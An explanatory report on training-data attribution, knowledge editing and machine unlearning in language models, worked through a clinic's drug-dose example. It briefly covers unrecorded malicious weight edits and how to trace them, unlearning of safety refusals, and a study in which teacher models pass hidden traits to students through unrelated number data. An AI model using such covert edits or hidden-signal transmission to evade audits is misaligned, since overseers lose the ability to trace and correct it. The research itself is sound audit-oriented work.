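The same data can also produce different models, because training usually starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order. Attribution methods normally predict the average over many such runs, but an auditor wants to know about the one model that gave the answer.

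Finally, adding up the scores of single examples assumes that their effects are independent. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives a counterexample with four groups of training data, in which a result appears only if the model trains on group 1 or 2 and also on group 3 or 4. A test that removes one group at a time would give every group a score of zero, even though removing groups 1 and 2 together makes the result disappear. The clinic's table showed the same problem with p and m3.

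### How well attribution predicts retraining

Researchers check attribution methods with the linear datamodeling score. They remove random parts of the training data, retrain the model each time, and compare the losses with the method's predictions. The score is a rank correlation. A score of 1 means the method ranked the retrained models by loss in the right order, and 0 means its predictions were unrelated to the results.

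MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom's method, avoids the Hessian by working backwards through the actual training run, starting from the loss on one answer. It adds up how much each example contributed at each training step. With all randomness fixed and 1% of the data removed, it scored 0.96 on ResNet-9, a small image classifier, where earlier methods scored about 0.25. It scored 0.97 on Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion weights, where earlier methods did no better than guessing. The comparison puts the earlier methods at a disadvantage because they predict an average over runs, not the result of one run.

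Tracing one answer takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. This took 15 minutes on one graphics processor for the image classifier, but for a model that took months to train, it would take several times that months-long computation. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) tries to spread the computation over many answers, since one backward pass can trace a weighted mix of them at once. The table gives the scores of MAGIC and the paper's less computationally demanding method, SPELL, for 500 answers with 1% of the data removed.

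| Method | Backward passes | Image classifier, 10 million weights | Language model, 92 million weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 500 | 0.91 | 0.995 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| SPELL | 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |

The language model results cover only fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples (2,048 in Chen and colleagues' test). They therefore don't cover facts that a model learned during pretraining, its first and much longer stage of training. MAGIC also needs the original data, the order of the examples and the settings, so an auditor can use it only if the developer kept them. Its predictions get worse as more data is removed. For the image classifier, the score fell from 0.91 to 0.78 when Chen and colleagues removed 5% of the data.

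The score can mislead because random differences between training runs lower it, as Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) show in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*. For ordinary correlation, the measured value is the true value divided by √(1 + λ/R), where R is the number of retrainings for each set of data and λ is the ratio of the variation due to chance to the variation due to the data. With five retrainings, even a perfect method would score only about 0.77 for ResNet-9, where λ was 3.43, and about 0.96 for GPT-2, a small language model, where λ was 0.39. Correcting for this noise gave equally accurate scores with two to five times fewer retrainings.

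An auditor needs to know whether the examples at the top of the list caused the answer, which random removal also doesn't quite show. *Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* came closer by retraining its test models from scratch without the 20, 50 or 100 top-ranked examples, but did this for only four pieces of text.

### Facts repeated in many documents

Yu and colleagues tested whether attribution methods can find the documents from which a model learned a fact. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights, on documents stating invented facts, such as the output of a made-up function, so the model could have learned these facts only from those documents. They then asked the model about each fact and checked whether each method ranked the documents stating it at the top.

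A method called TRAK found about 90% of the right documents when there was one document per fact, but less than 10% when there were 50 differently worded documents per fact. With the same change, another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. Adding documents phrased like the question but about a different function reduced TRAK's score to almost zero. Ordinary keyword search did well throughout because the invented names were easy to match.

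Yu and colleagues traced part of the problem to the loss. If the model assigns probability p to a word, the usual loss multiplies that word's gradient by 1 − p. For a word the model predicts with 99% confidence, only 1% of the gradient is left, even if that word states the fact. They switched to a loss without this factor and counted only the highest-scoring words in each document. Together, these changes raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points. On a separate benchmark, the new loss also improved predictions of the results of retraining by up to 4.9 times.

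Finding every document that states a fact doesn't show which ones the model's answer depends on. If 50 documents give the usual dose as 10 mg, retraining without one of them probably wouldn't change the answer. This makes a false leaflet in the training data harder to investigate than a false record in the clinic's memory. The developer can look up which versions of the model were trained on the leaflet, but has no record linking the leaflet to the answers it affected. The leaflet's influence has to be estimated separately for each answer, and a low estimate doesn't rule out influence if other documents repeat the same error.

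## Changing one fact inside a trained model

Suppose the clinic's model learned from drug leaflets that the usual dose of drug A is 10 mg a day, and the manufacturer lowers it to 5 mg from 1 September. If the dose were stored in an external memory, the clinic would write a new record and mark the old one as superseded. But the model's weights contain no such record, and retraining the whole model to change one number would cost far too much.

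Knowledge editing makes a small, calculated change to a model's weights to change one of its answers. The model should give the new answer even when the question is worded differently, and its other answers should stay the same.

### How ROME chooses a layer

Many editing methods build on ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) described in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. ROME treats a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "drug A", "usual dose" and "10 mg". To find where a model recalls a fact, the researchers ran it three times:

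1. They gave the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and saved its activations, the numbers that each layer computes on the way to the answer, "Seattle".
2. They added random noise to the numbers representing "Space Needle", which usually made the model lose the answer.
3. They repeated the noisy run but restored one saved activation. If "Seattle" became likely again, that activation carried information about the fact.

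They repeated this procedure, called causal tracing, for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one activation in layer 15, at the end of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. The effect came mainly from the middle layers' feed-forward parts, which process each word separately, so ROME edits one of those parts.

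### The rank-one update

A feed-forward layer has two matrices, and ROME treats the second, W, as a table of keys and values. The first matrix helps turn the subject into a list of numbers, the key. Multiplying W by the key gives another list, the value, which represents what the layer recalls about the subject. ROME replaces W with a new matrix Ŵ:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

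- k\* is the subject's key, averaged over short random texts that end with its name.
- v\* is the value that makes the model give the new answer. ROME finds it by adjusting the layer's output until the model predicts that answer, while trying to preserve the model's general description of the subject.
- Wk\* is the current value, so v\* − Wk\* is the change needed.
- C summarises the keys that the layer normally receives, estimated from Wikipedia text. Its inverse, C⁻¹, steers the change away from directions that other keys use heavily.
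- ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. Λ is a column, and multiplying it by a row gives a matrix whose rows are all multiples of that row, which is what "rank-one" means.

Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*. For any other key k, the output changes by Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk, so subjects with similar keys change too.

In a toy version, each key has two numbers, each value is a dose in milligrams, and C is the identity matrix, which has no effect. W starts as (10, 5), drug A's key is (1, 0) and drug B's is (0.6, 0.8), so both drugs have a dose of 10. Changing drug A's dose to 5 makes W (5, 5), which also changes drug B's dose to 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7, although nobody edited it. Real keys have thousands of numbers, which leaves more room to keep the keys of different subjects apart.

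Meng and colleagues tested ROME by inserting false statements into GPT-2 XL. The new answer became more probable than the old one in essentially every case, and in 96.4% of reworded questions. For similar subjects that should not have changed, the right answer was still more probable than the inserted one 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before the edits. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced that figure to 40.4%.

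A successful edit can still cause the model to produce made-up claims. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model generated text saying he was known for inventing the first vaccine. ROME edits also work in only one direction, so adding the fact that drug A's usual dose is 5 mg does not make the model name drug A when asked which drug has that dose.

### Editing thousands of facts at once with MEMIT

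Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended ROME to many facts at once. Their method, MEMIT, spreads each change over several layers and calculates the changes for all the new facts together. In each layer, the change to the matrix is:

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

K₁ contains the keys of the new facts, and R contains the changes their values need. C₀ summarizes the existing keys, multiplied by a number that sets how strongly to protect old facts. ROME stores the new value exactly, while MEMIT minimizes the total error over old and new facts.

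The toy matrix shows why it helps to calculate the changes together. If the clinic repairs drug B with a second ROME edit, the matrix becomes (6.8, 7.4), which returns drug B to 10 but moves drug A from 5 to 6.8. Solving for both drugs at once gives (5, 8.75), which keeps drug A at 5 and drug B at 10.

With 10,000 edits to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, MEMIT made the new answer more probable than the old one in 98.9% of cases. For similar subjects that were not edited, the share of cases in which the right answer was more probable than the new one fell from 83.5% to 73.7%. ROME, which made the edits one at a time, had results that began to deteriorate at 32 edits.

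MEMIT accepts only one object for each subject and relation, so the clinic cannot enter both 10 mg and 5 mg as the usual dose of drug A and rely on the model to infer when each applied.

### Causal tracing does not show where to edit

ROME's choice of layer was based on averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* whether tracing an individual fact shows where to edit it. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, edited each one at several layers, and measured how much each edit raised the new answer's probability, as a fraction of the maximum possible rise.

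At layer 6, ROME's usual choice for this model, edits were slightly less successful where tracing had found a stronger effect (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Tracing was barely more useful when the goal was to erase or strengthen a fact.

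Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. If so, traces of the old dose could remain in the weights after a successful edit. Their experiments used models with at most 6 billion weights, so larger models might behave differently. Researchers were still developing "locate-then-edit" methods in late 2026, but this evidence suggests that test edits are a better way to choose a layer than tracing the fact.

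### Facts that follow from the edited one

If the usual dose of drug A falls from 10 mg to 5 mg, a month's supply contains half as much of the drug. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call such consequences ripple effects. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, tests whether a model gets them right by asking follow-up questions after an edit. It counts only edits that worked and questions whose underlying facts the model knew before the edit. The table gives GPT-2 XL's average accuracy on these questions, with examples for an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling.

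| What the question tests | Example | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| A logical consequence | Who is the new sibling's sibling? | 26.5% | 29.0% |
| A fact about the new answer | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | 37.9% | 35.3% |
| An indirect route to the subject | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | 37.7% | 39.1% |
| A fact that should not change | Who is Prince's mother? | 37.6% | 39.1% |

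The last row shows damage to other facts about the same subject, so after editing drug A's dose, the clinic should also check what the model answers about the drug's side effects. But edits carried over to other names for the subject with at least 86.8% accuracy in every setting.

When an edit failed to spread, the model often gave neither the old answer nor the right new one. In a sample of ROME's failures on LLaMA, a model with 7 billion weights, 20.5% of the answers were the old one, 45% were non-answers such as "unknown", and the rest were wrong or unrelated.

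Putting the new fact in the prompt, in a sentence beginning "Imagine that", worked better, beating ROME by an average of 29 percentage points on LLaMA. The clinic could therefore keep the new dose in its external memory and include it in the prompt. Storing it there would also give the correction an address, a source and a date.

It is unclear how much newer models have improved. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) repeated the test with 100 edits on models including LLaMA-3 and Qwen2.5. Between 18 and 99 edits passed the initial check, depending on the model and method, so the scores cover different facts and cannot be compared fairly.

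Another test uses negated questions. A model that has learned that the usual dose is now 5 mg should not answer "5 mg" when asked which dose is not usual. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) used such questions and concluded that most of the apparent success of model editing came from shortcuts that push the model towards the new answer regardless of the question's meaning.

### Editing in realistic use

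Early tests also made edits look more reliable than they were. Many used teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct earlier words of the answer while it predicts the next one. They also cut off the output at the length of the correct answer. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, instead let edited models write freely and used another model to judge the answers. Six methods corrected an average of 38.5% of the questions that Llama-2-7B had answered wrongly, while earlier work reported success rates of about 96%.

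Much of the difference came from the text the models generated after the right answer. In one comparison on Llama-3-8B, ROME scored 95.4% when the researchers cut the answer at the expected length and 47.8% when the model generated text until it stopped on its own. One edited model correctly gave the date of April Fools' Day as 1 April, then added that 1 April ends at noon on 2 April.

*EtCon* (2025) adds a second training stage after the edit, in which the model generates its own answers and is trained to use the new fact in them. In tests with free-form answers, this improved reliability and performance on reworded questions by 35% to 50% over strong alternatives.

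### Long sequences of edits

Corrections usually arrive one at a time, and each edit changes weights that earlier edits rely on. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits in a row, average success fell to about 10%. ROME and MEMIT each got at most 0.2% of the edited questions right, and the models also lost most of their unrelated knowledge. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) attributes such damage to gradual distortion of the weight matrices' strongest patterns, which support the model's general abilities. Its remedy filters out the parts of each update that would disturb those patterns.

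Newer methods last much longer. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) examined two of them, UltraEdit and RLEdit, over 20,000 edits in 200 steps. Both normalise their updates, which limits the updates' size and reduces interference between them. Removing this step made performance collapse immediately.

Editing facts in sequence still works less well than editing them in one batch. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (November 2026) compared the two approaches on Llama-3-8B. Batch editing remained effective at 10,000 facts, while the best sequential methods performed far worse. Results also vary between models. In the tests in *ALOE* (2026), AlphaEdit, which tries to confine changes to directions that existing facts do not use, was the strongest established method overall, but on Llama-3.1-8B it scored only 0.33 to 0.58 out of 1 for leaving unrelated answers unchanged.

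The clinic could avoid a long sequence of edits by keeping the original checkpoint and applying all its current corrections to it in one batch whenever any of them change. This requires a complete list of the corrections.

Later training can also undo edits. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) found that ordinary fine-tuning reduced editing success by an average of 38.1%. LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights, reduced it by 28.7%. An operator therefore has to retest every edit after each training run.

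### What an edit leaves in the weights

After an edit, the weights hold no supersession link from 5 mg back to 10 mg, and no record of the manufacturer's notice, the date or the reason for the change. *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models* (Raeesi and Roed, 2026) contrasts ROME and MEMIT with models that keep facts in a database. Those models could store a supersession link in the database.

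An investigator can sometimes recover part of the change from the weights alone. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 600 edited weight matrices to name the new answer that each edit had inserted. It was right for 96.5% of ROME edits to Llama-3-8B but for less than 3% of AlphaEdit edits. Identifying which of 30 relations an edit involved was harder, with 26.6% accuracy for ROME edits to Llama-3-8B.

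Youssef and colleagues also tried to reverse edits without the original weights. They split the edited matrix into simple patterns ordered by strength and removed the strongest, where a ROME edit tends to be concentrated. This restored the model's original next word for up to 94% of edits to GPT-2 XL, 80% to Llama-3-8B and 63% to Qwen2.5-7B. For MEMIT edits to Qwen2.5-7B, the best result was 55%.

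These methods may help investigate a malicious edit that nobody recorded. They cannot replace a log, because even a perfect reversal would recover only the earlier answer, not where it came from or why someone changed it.

### What the edit log must hold

The earlier belief, its source and the reason for the change have to be in a log outside the model. An old checkpoint can show what the model used to answer, but not why someone changed it. For drug A, the log entry would contain:

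| What to record | Entry for drug A | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Model before and after | Fingerprints of both checkpoint files | Matching a past answer to the weights that produced it |
| The change | Usual dose, 10 mg to 5 mg, with the exact prompt | Showing what the model answered before |
| Source and reason | The manufacturer's notice, and who approved the edit | Telling a new dose from a corrected mistake |
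| Two dates | Valid from 1 September, edited on 8 September | Explaining an answer of 10 mg on 5 September |
| Method | Code version, layers, settings, random seed and the matrix C | Repeating the edit |
| Means of reversal | The exact weight change, or the earlier checkpoint | Undoing the edit |
| Place in the history | The edit it replaces, and its batch or position in the sequence | Rebuilding the model without it |
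| Tests | Reworded, related and unrelated questions, with answers before and after | Finding damage, and testing again after later training |

Whoever edits the model should first ask it the question and log its answer, since the model may never have given the answer in the leaflet. Training-data attribution gives only an estimate of where the old answer came from, so the source may stay unknown, in which case the log entry should mark it that way.

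A ROME edit takes little space to store. For a matrix of 4,096 by 16,384 numbers, the change has 67 million entries, but a log can store it as one column and one row, a total of 20,480 numbers. Subtracting the change restores the old matrix, apart from rounding, if nothing else has altered the weights since.

Subtracting an edit can go wrong if other edits followed it. In the toy example, the clinic lowered drug A to 5 and then repaired drug B. If it subtracts only the first edit, drug A gives 11.8 and drug B gives 13, although both originally gave 10. The second edit still corrects for damage that the subtraction has removed. The clinic should undo edits in reverse order, or return to the original checkpoint and apply the remaining edits as a batch.

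The log also keeps the old answer in readable form, so if someone later asks the clinic to erase the source of that answer, the clinic will have to deal with the log entry too. The edit does not count as erasure. According to *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), editing replaces an association and supports a claim of removal only to the extent that someone has tested for the old association's remaining influence.

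## Removing training data from a finished model

Suppose the clinic trained a model on its patients' messages, including m2, and the patient then asks the clinic to erase that message. Deleting m2 and its closure from the external memory leaves the model unchanged.

The surest way to remove m2 is to delete it from the training data and train a new model from scratch. Researchers often call this the "gold standard", but it is usually too expensive for today's largest models (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024, *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*). Unlearning methods try to get a similar result by changing the finished model. They divide the training data into a forget set, here m2, and a retain set, which is everything else.

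### Why a training example has no address

A toy model with two weights shows what unlearning has to achieve. The model multiplies each of its two inputs by a weight and adds the results, so its prediction is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. It has two training examples:

- Example A has inputs (1, 0) and the correct answer 1.
- Example B has inputs (1, 1) and the correct answer 3.

The weights (1, 2) fit both examples exactly. If the operator trains on B alone, many pairs of weights would fit, and training that starts from (0, 0) ends at the smallest pair, (1.5, 1.5). Both weights change, even though A's second input is zero and w₂ therefore plays no part in predicting A. Fitting A required w₁ to be 1, so w₂ had to be 2 to fit B. Because A affected both weights, deleting or resetting one of them cannot remove its influence.

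Gradient ascent, the simplest unlearning method, reverses training by changing the weights to raise the loss on an example. If the loss is half the squared error, its gradient on A is (w₁ − 1, 0). This is zero at (1, 2), so gradient ascent on A leaves the weights unchanged. If w₁ were slightly off 1, each step would push it further away, but w₂ would stay at 2, so gradient ascent on A can never reach (1.5, 1.5). Even if w₁ reached 1.5, the model would predict 3.5 for B instead of 3.

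### Gradient ascent and NPO in language models

For a language model, gradient ascent minimises this loss:

L_GA = average over the forget set of log π(y|x)

Here π(y|x) is the probability the model gives to text y after prompt x. Lowering L_GA makes the forget set less probable, but the logarithm of a probability has no lower limit. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) shows that the gradient stays roughly the same size after the model has stopped predicting the text. The weights therefore keep changing, and the model soon loses its general abilities and writes gibberish. Zhang and colleagues call this catastrophic collapse.

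Their alternative, negative preference optimisation (NPO), adapts a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. NPO treats the forget set as worse answers with no better ones to match:

L_NPO = (2/β) × average over the forget set of log(1 + (π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))^β)

π₀ is the probability from the model before unlearning, and the operator chooses β, a positive number. The gradient for each example is the gradient-ascent one multiplied by 2π^β / (π^β + π₀^β). This factor is 1 at the start. With β = 1, it drops to about 0.02 once the text is a hundred times less probable than before, so NPO nearly stops working on text that the model no longer predicts. With β = 0.1 the factor is still 0.77 at that point, and as β approaches zero, NPO turns into gradient ascent. For a simple classifier, Zhang and colleagues proved that gradient ascent moves the weights away in proportion to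 the number of steps, while NPO moves them only in proportion to its logarithm.

They tested both methods on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 invented authors. When a model had to forget 5% of the authors, only versions of NPO gave answers that a statistical test could not distinguish from those of a retrained model. At 10%, NPO needed additional training on the retain set to pass the test while preserving the model's other abilities. Passing is weak evidence, because a test on at most 300 questions can miss differences.

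The unlearned models answered questions about forgotten authors with fluent but false details. A model that had unlearned m2 might likewise invent a dose. A retrained model might do so too, so an invented dose is a risk for users but not a sign that unlearning failed. NPO would not help the toy model, because it only rescales a gradient that is zero.

### Measuring the distance to a retrained model

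Retrain equivalence is the goal that an unlearned model behaves like one trained from scratch on the retain set alone. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, define it with a distance:

d = average over test inputs of (unlearned model's prediction − retrained model's prediction)²

An unlearned model meets the goal if d is at most a small tolerance ε. In the toy example, the original model predicts 1 and 3 for the two inputs, and the retrained model predicts 1.5 and 3. The distance before unlearning is therefore (0.25 + 0) / 2 = 0.125.

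Because training is partly random, the strict version of the goal, which Xu and colleagues call exact unlearning, requires comparing the full range of models that each procedure could produce. Showing that two models agree on a finite list of prompts does not establish it.

### Training order changes what unlearning does

Retrain equivalence treats the training data as a single collection, but developers train language models in stages, and their order affects the result. Suppose the toy model learns A and B in separate stages, with each stage moving the weights just far enough to fit the new example. The operator then runs 50 steps of gradient ascent on A, each a tenth of the gradient.

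| Training | Weights before unlearning | Weights after unlearning A |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | (2, 1) | (118.4, 1) |
| B, then A | (1, 1.5) | (1, 1.5) |
| B alone, the target | (1.5, 1.5) | Not needed |

The same procedure sends one model far past the target and leaves the other where it was.

Yu and colleagues proved a general version of this for linear models with more weights than the data can determine. They trained two models on the same two datasets in opposite orders and ran the same gradient ascent on both, using only the forget set. After enough steps t, the distance between the two models' predictions satisfies:

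d ≥ C(1 + ρ)²ᵗ

C depends on how much the models initially differed in the directions that the forget set affects, and on how strongly changes in those directions affect the models' outputs on the test inputs. The growth rate ρ is positive and increases with the step size; in the toy example it is 0.1. Because the models move apart exponentially, they cannot both stay close to the same retrained model.

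In practice, operators may stop gradient ascent before the training order matters, because long runs ruin the model. Yu and colleagues therefore tested five Llama and Qwen models with between 1 and 14 billion weights. They trained four copies of each on the same four datasets, changing only the position of the refusals: general instructions, TOFU's invented authors, mathematics and refusals of unsafe requests. They then made every copy unlearn the refusals, using gradient ascent, NPO or SimNPO, a variant of NPO that drops the comparison with the original model.

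The copies diverged within a few steps. The table shows how far the average log probability of a refusal fell after one pass of gradient ascent over the forget set. The columns are not comparable because unlearning used a lower learning rate for the two largest models.

| Position of the refusals | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Llama 13B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7.9 | 14.9 | 0.48 | 5.3 | 0.12 |
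| Second | 5.3 | 7.2 | 0.33 | 10.1 | 1.4 |
| Third | 6.3 | 8.2 | 0.62 | 8.1 | 2.7 |
| Last | 0.18 | 2.9 | 0.15 | 0.55 | −0.86 |

Unlearning was slowest when the refusals came last, which Yu and colleagues call the recency effect. For Qwen 14B, refusals even became more probable. Yu and colleagues report one exception among the 15 combinations of model and method, but their scores show two, both with SimNPO. The toy model suggests that the effect arises partly because a model that has just learned an example fits it closely, which makes the gradient small. But Yu and colleagues also found pairs of copies that started with nearly identical predictions and still diverged, so an operator cannot predict the outcome just by testing the model beforehand.

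The order also changed the side effects. For the two largest models, the loss of accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, varied by over 20 percentage points between orders. In a separate test, a 3-billion-weight model learned two wordings of each unsafe answer and then unlearned one of them. Only the unlearned wording became less probable with four of the six training orders, while both wordings did with the other two.

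These experiments compared the copies with each other, not with retrained models, so they show that the results differ but not which copy came closest to the goal. The forget set contained 4,500 examples that taught a habit of refusing, so the results might be different for a single patient's message.

### Using the training history

The result does not cover methods that use the retain set, methods that prepare for removal during training, or certified methods that need more access to the model or data. Yu and colleagues describe an "impossibility triangle" in which no unlearning method for a model trained in stages can simultaneously achieve retrain equivalence, use gradients from the forget set alone, and ignore the training history. A developer who has recorded that history can give up the third property by using a method that takes the history into account.

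Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Past*, describe such a method, Model State Arithmetic (MSA). It needs a checkpoint from before the model saw the forget set:

1. Train a copy of the old checkpoint on the forget set.
2. Subtract the old checkpoint's weights from the copy's weights. The difference estimates what the forget set does to the model.
3. Subtract this difference, multiplied by a chosen factor, from the final model.

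Suppose the toy model learned B first and then A, ending at (1, 1.5). The checkpoint before A was (1.5, 1.5), and training it on A changes the weights by (−0.5, 0). Subtracting that change from the final model gives (1.5, 1.5), which is exactly the retrained model. If the toy model learned A first, the only checkpoint before A is (0, 0), and training it on A changes the weights by (1, 0). Subtracting that change from the final model, (2, 1), gives (1, 1), which predicts 2 for B instead of the retrained model's 3.

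The method works less well here because B came between the checkpoint and the final model. Rezaei and colleagues likewise found that checkpoints closer to the forget set worked better, although checkpoints from hundreds of billions of tokens (words or parts of words) earlier could still work. MSA often did better than existing methods on three benchmarks. One of these, RESTOR, trains a model on false statements about well-known subjects and tests whether unlearning restores the answers it gave before.

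To use MSA, the clinic would need to know when its model was first trained on m2 and still have a checkpoint from before that point. Rezaei and colleagues urge developers to index when a model is trained on each piece of information. The clinic should therefore record each training stage's position in the sequence, its exact data and settings, and the checkpoints before and after it. The same record should include unlearning runs, because each one is another stage.

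### Knowledge holes

Unlearning can also remove knowledge that nobody asked to remove. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko, Just and colleagues, 2025) defines a knowledge hole as a valid question whose answer is not in the forget set, but which the original model answers well and the unlearned model answers badly.

They used two methods to find questions that the unlearned model answered poorly. In the first, a language model wrote harmless "adjacent" questions using keywords from the forget set. If the forget set explained how to mix two dangerous chemicals, for example, an adjacent question might be about mixing ingredients in cooking. In the second, they trained another model to write "latent" questions on any subject, rewarding it when the unlearned model answered poorly. A judge model scored every answer from 1 to 10.

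The table shows the share of answers that received the lowest score after unlearning. Before unlearning, this share was at most 1%. MMLU is a widely used multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Unlearning method | Adjacent questions | Latent questions | MMLU, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, with random answers to forget-set prompts | 38.5% | 89.4% | 53.5%, 51.2% |
| Gradient ascent, with a penalty for changing other answers | 75.2% | 89.4% | 53.5%, 51.6% |
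| NPO, with training on the retain set | 31.7% | 82.3% | 53.5%, 53.6% |
| RMU, which disturbs the model's internal activations | 45.7% | 98.7% | 58.5%, 57.4% |

Ko and colleagues kept only the latent questions that had produced the worst answers during their search, so high failure rates were almost guaranteed. These questions show that holes exist but don't measure how common they are. The adjacent questions are a fairer test because nobody selected them for causing failures. On these, between a third and three quarters of the answers became nearly useless, while MMLU scores barely changed. After unlearning hazardous biology, one model could not give a coherent answer about how virology relates to other sciences.

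MMLU may miss this damage partly because its questions are multiple choice. Scores on MT-Bench, which tests written answers, fell by 0.3 to 1.6 points out of 10.

Repairing the holes caused new problems. Ko and colleagues took a model that had stopped giving harmful answers and trained it on the questions it now failed. In one version, its answers to adjacent questions returned to normal, but 90% of those on the forget set were harmful again. In another, 10% were harmful, and a new search found many more holes. They also tried adding the failed questions to the retain set and unlearning again from the original model. Over three rounds, the share of useless answers to adjacent questions went from 38.5% to 8.1%, then 65.2%, then 27.6%.

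The experiments used models with 7 billion weights, and larger models may be less fragile. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports preliminary evidence of similar holes in models that also process images. As with an edit, the clinic should compare the model's answers to related questions before and after unlearning m2.

### Removing data, suppressing answers and meeting a goal

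Even a perfectly retrained model may not give the patient what she wants. Bogen and colleagues separate three things that people often call unlearning or expect from it: removing data from a model, suppressing certain outputs, and achieving a legal or social purpose.

Removing training data means eliminating its influence on the weights, which in practice requires retraining the model without it. The retrained model may still be able to produce the same information. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on openly licensed pictures, which can still draw something resembling Mickey Mouse because those pictures included people's holiday photographs. A model can also infer facts about someone from data about similar people. If the clinic retrains without m2, a user who describes the patient might still get a plausible dose based on other patients'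 records.

Suppression makes an output less likely but leaves the data's influence in place. Bogen and colleagues classify filters as suppression, along with most methods that further train a finished language model. By this classification, gradient ascent and NPO are suppression unless someone shows that they also removed the data's influence. Attackers can sometimes recover what such methods seemed to remove. Suppression can even require an operator to keep the information, because a filter that blocks the patient's dose has to recognise it.

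Whether removal or suppression is enough depends on the purpose. If the patient objects that the clinic trained on her message without permission, removal may be enough, even if the model can still guess her dose from data the clinic is allowed to use. If she fears that a colleague will learn her dose from the assistant, suppression matters more. Neither approach controls what people do with other outputs. A user might combine several harmless answers to work out the dose, or put the dose into the prompt and ask the model to reason about it.

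The clinic first has to decide what belongs in the forget set. Bogen and colleagues point out that developers rarely organise training examples by provenance, such as by the person they concern. If someone asks for their photographs to be removed, the developer has to decide whether to include family pictures and pictures with that person in the background. The clinic can easily find m2 if the training data keep the message identifiers. The summary s and profile entry p may also have been in the training data, and the derivation graph would identify them. Xu and colleagues warn that a forget set assembled for convenience can omit records that contributed to what the model learned.

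### Fine-tuned, merged and distilled copies

By the time the patient makes her request, the clinic may have built other models from the one that learned m2. Unlearning changes only the model it runs on. The toy model shows how a copy can inherit what its parent learned from A:

- **Fine-tuning** starts from the parent's weights. If the operator trains (1, 2) on a new example with inputs (0, 1) and answer 4, the weights become (1, 4), and the model still predicts 1 for A.
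- **Merging** combines the weights of several models, often by averaging them. The average of (1, 2) and the clean model (1.5, 1.5) is (1.25, 1.75), which predicts 1.25 for A, halfway between its parents.
- **Distillation** trains a new model, the student, on the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. If the teacher has weights (1, 2), it answers 2 for the inputs (0, 1) and 4 for (2, 1). A student that fits both answers must also have weights (1, 2), so it predicts 1 for A without ever having seen A.

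Language models inherit much less exactly through distillation. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher with 12 billion weights on a million web texts, then trained a student with 1.4 billion weights on the same texts to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. They also trained a comparison model of the student's size on the texts in the ordinary way. An example counted as memorised if a model, given 50 tokens of it, produced exactly the next 50.

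The teacher had memorised 1,955 examples that the comparison model had not, and the student reproduced only 18 of them. A student trained on the teacher's text instead of its probabilities reproduced 50. Borkar and colleagues also trained a new student with the same teacher, but removed from its training data the 706 examples that the first student had memorised. The new student memorised only four examples, none of them among the 706. This suggests that the first student had recited those texts mainly because it had trained on them itself.

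This evidence is reassuring only about exact wording, since a student could learn the patient's dose without memorising her message. The rates also depend on the task. Borkar and colleagues cite earlier work on machine translation in which students typically inherited what their teachers had memorised. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) points out that a teacher that can recite its training data exposes any student trained on its outputs to that data.

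Teacher models can also pass on traits through data that seem unrelated to them. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le, Chua and colleagues (2026) gave a teacher model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write only sequences of numbers. A student trained on the numbers also came to favour owls. Searching the student's training data for owls would not reveal the source of this preference. According to Nature Asia, the mechanism is unclear and the traits tested were simple, so the experiment does not show that a patient's dose could be passed on this way.

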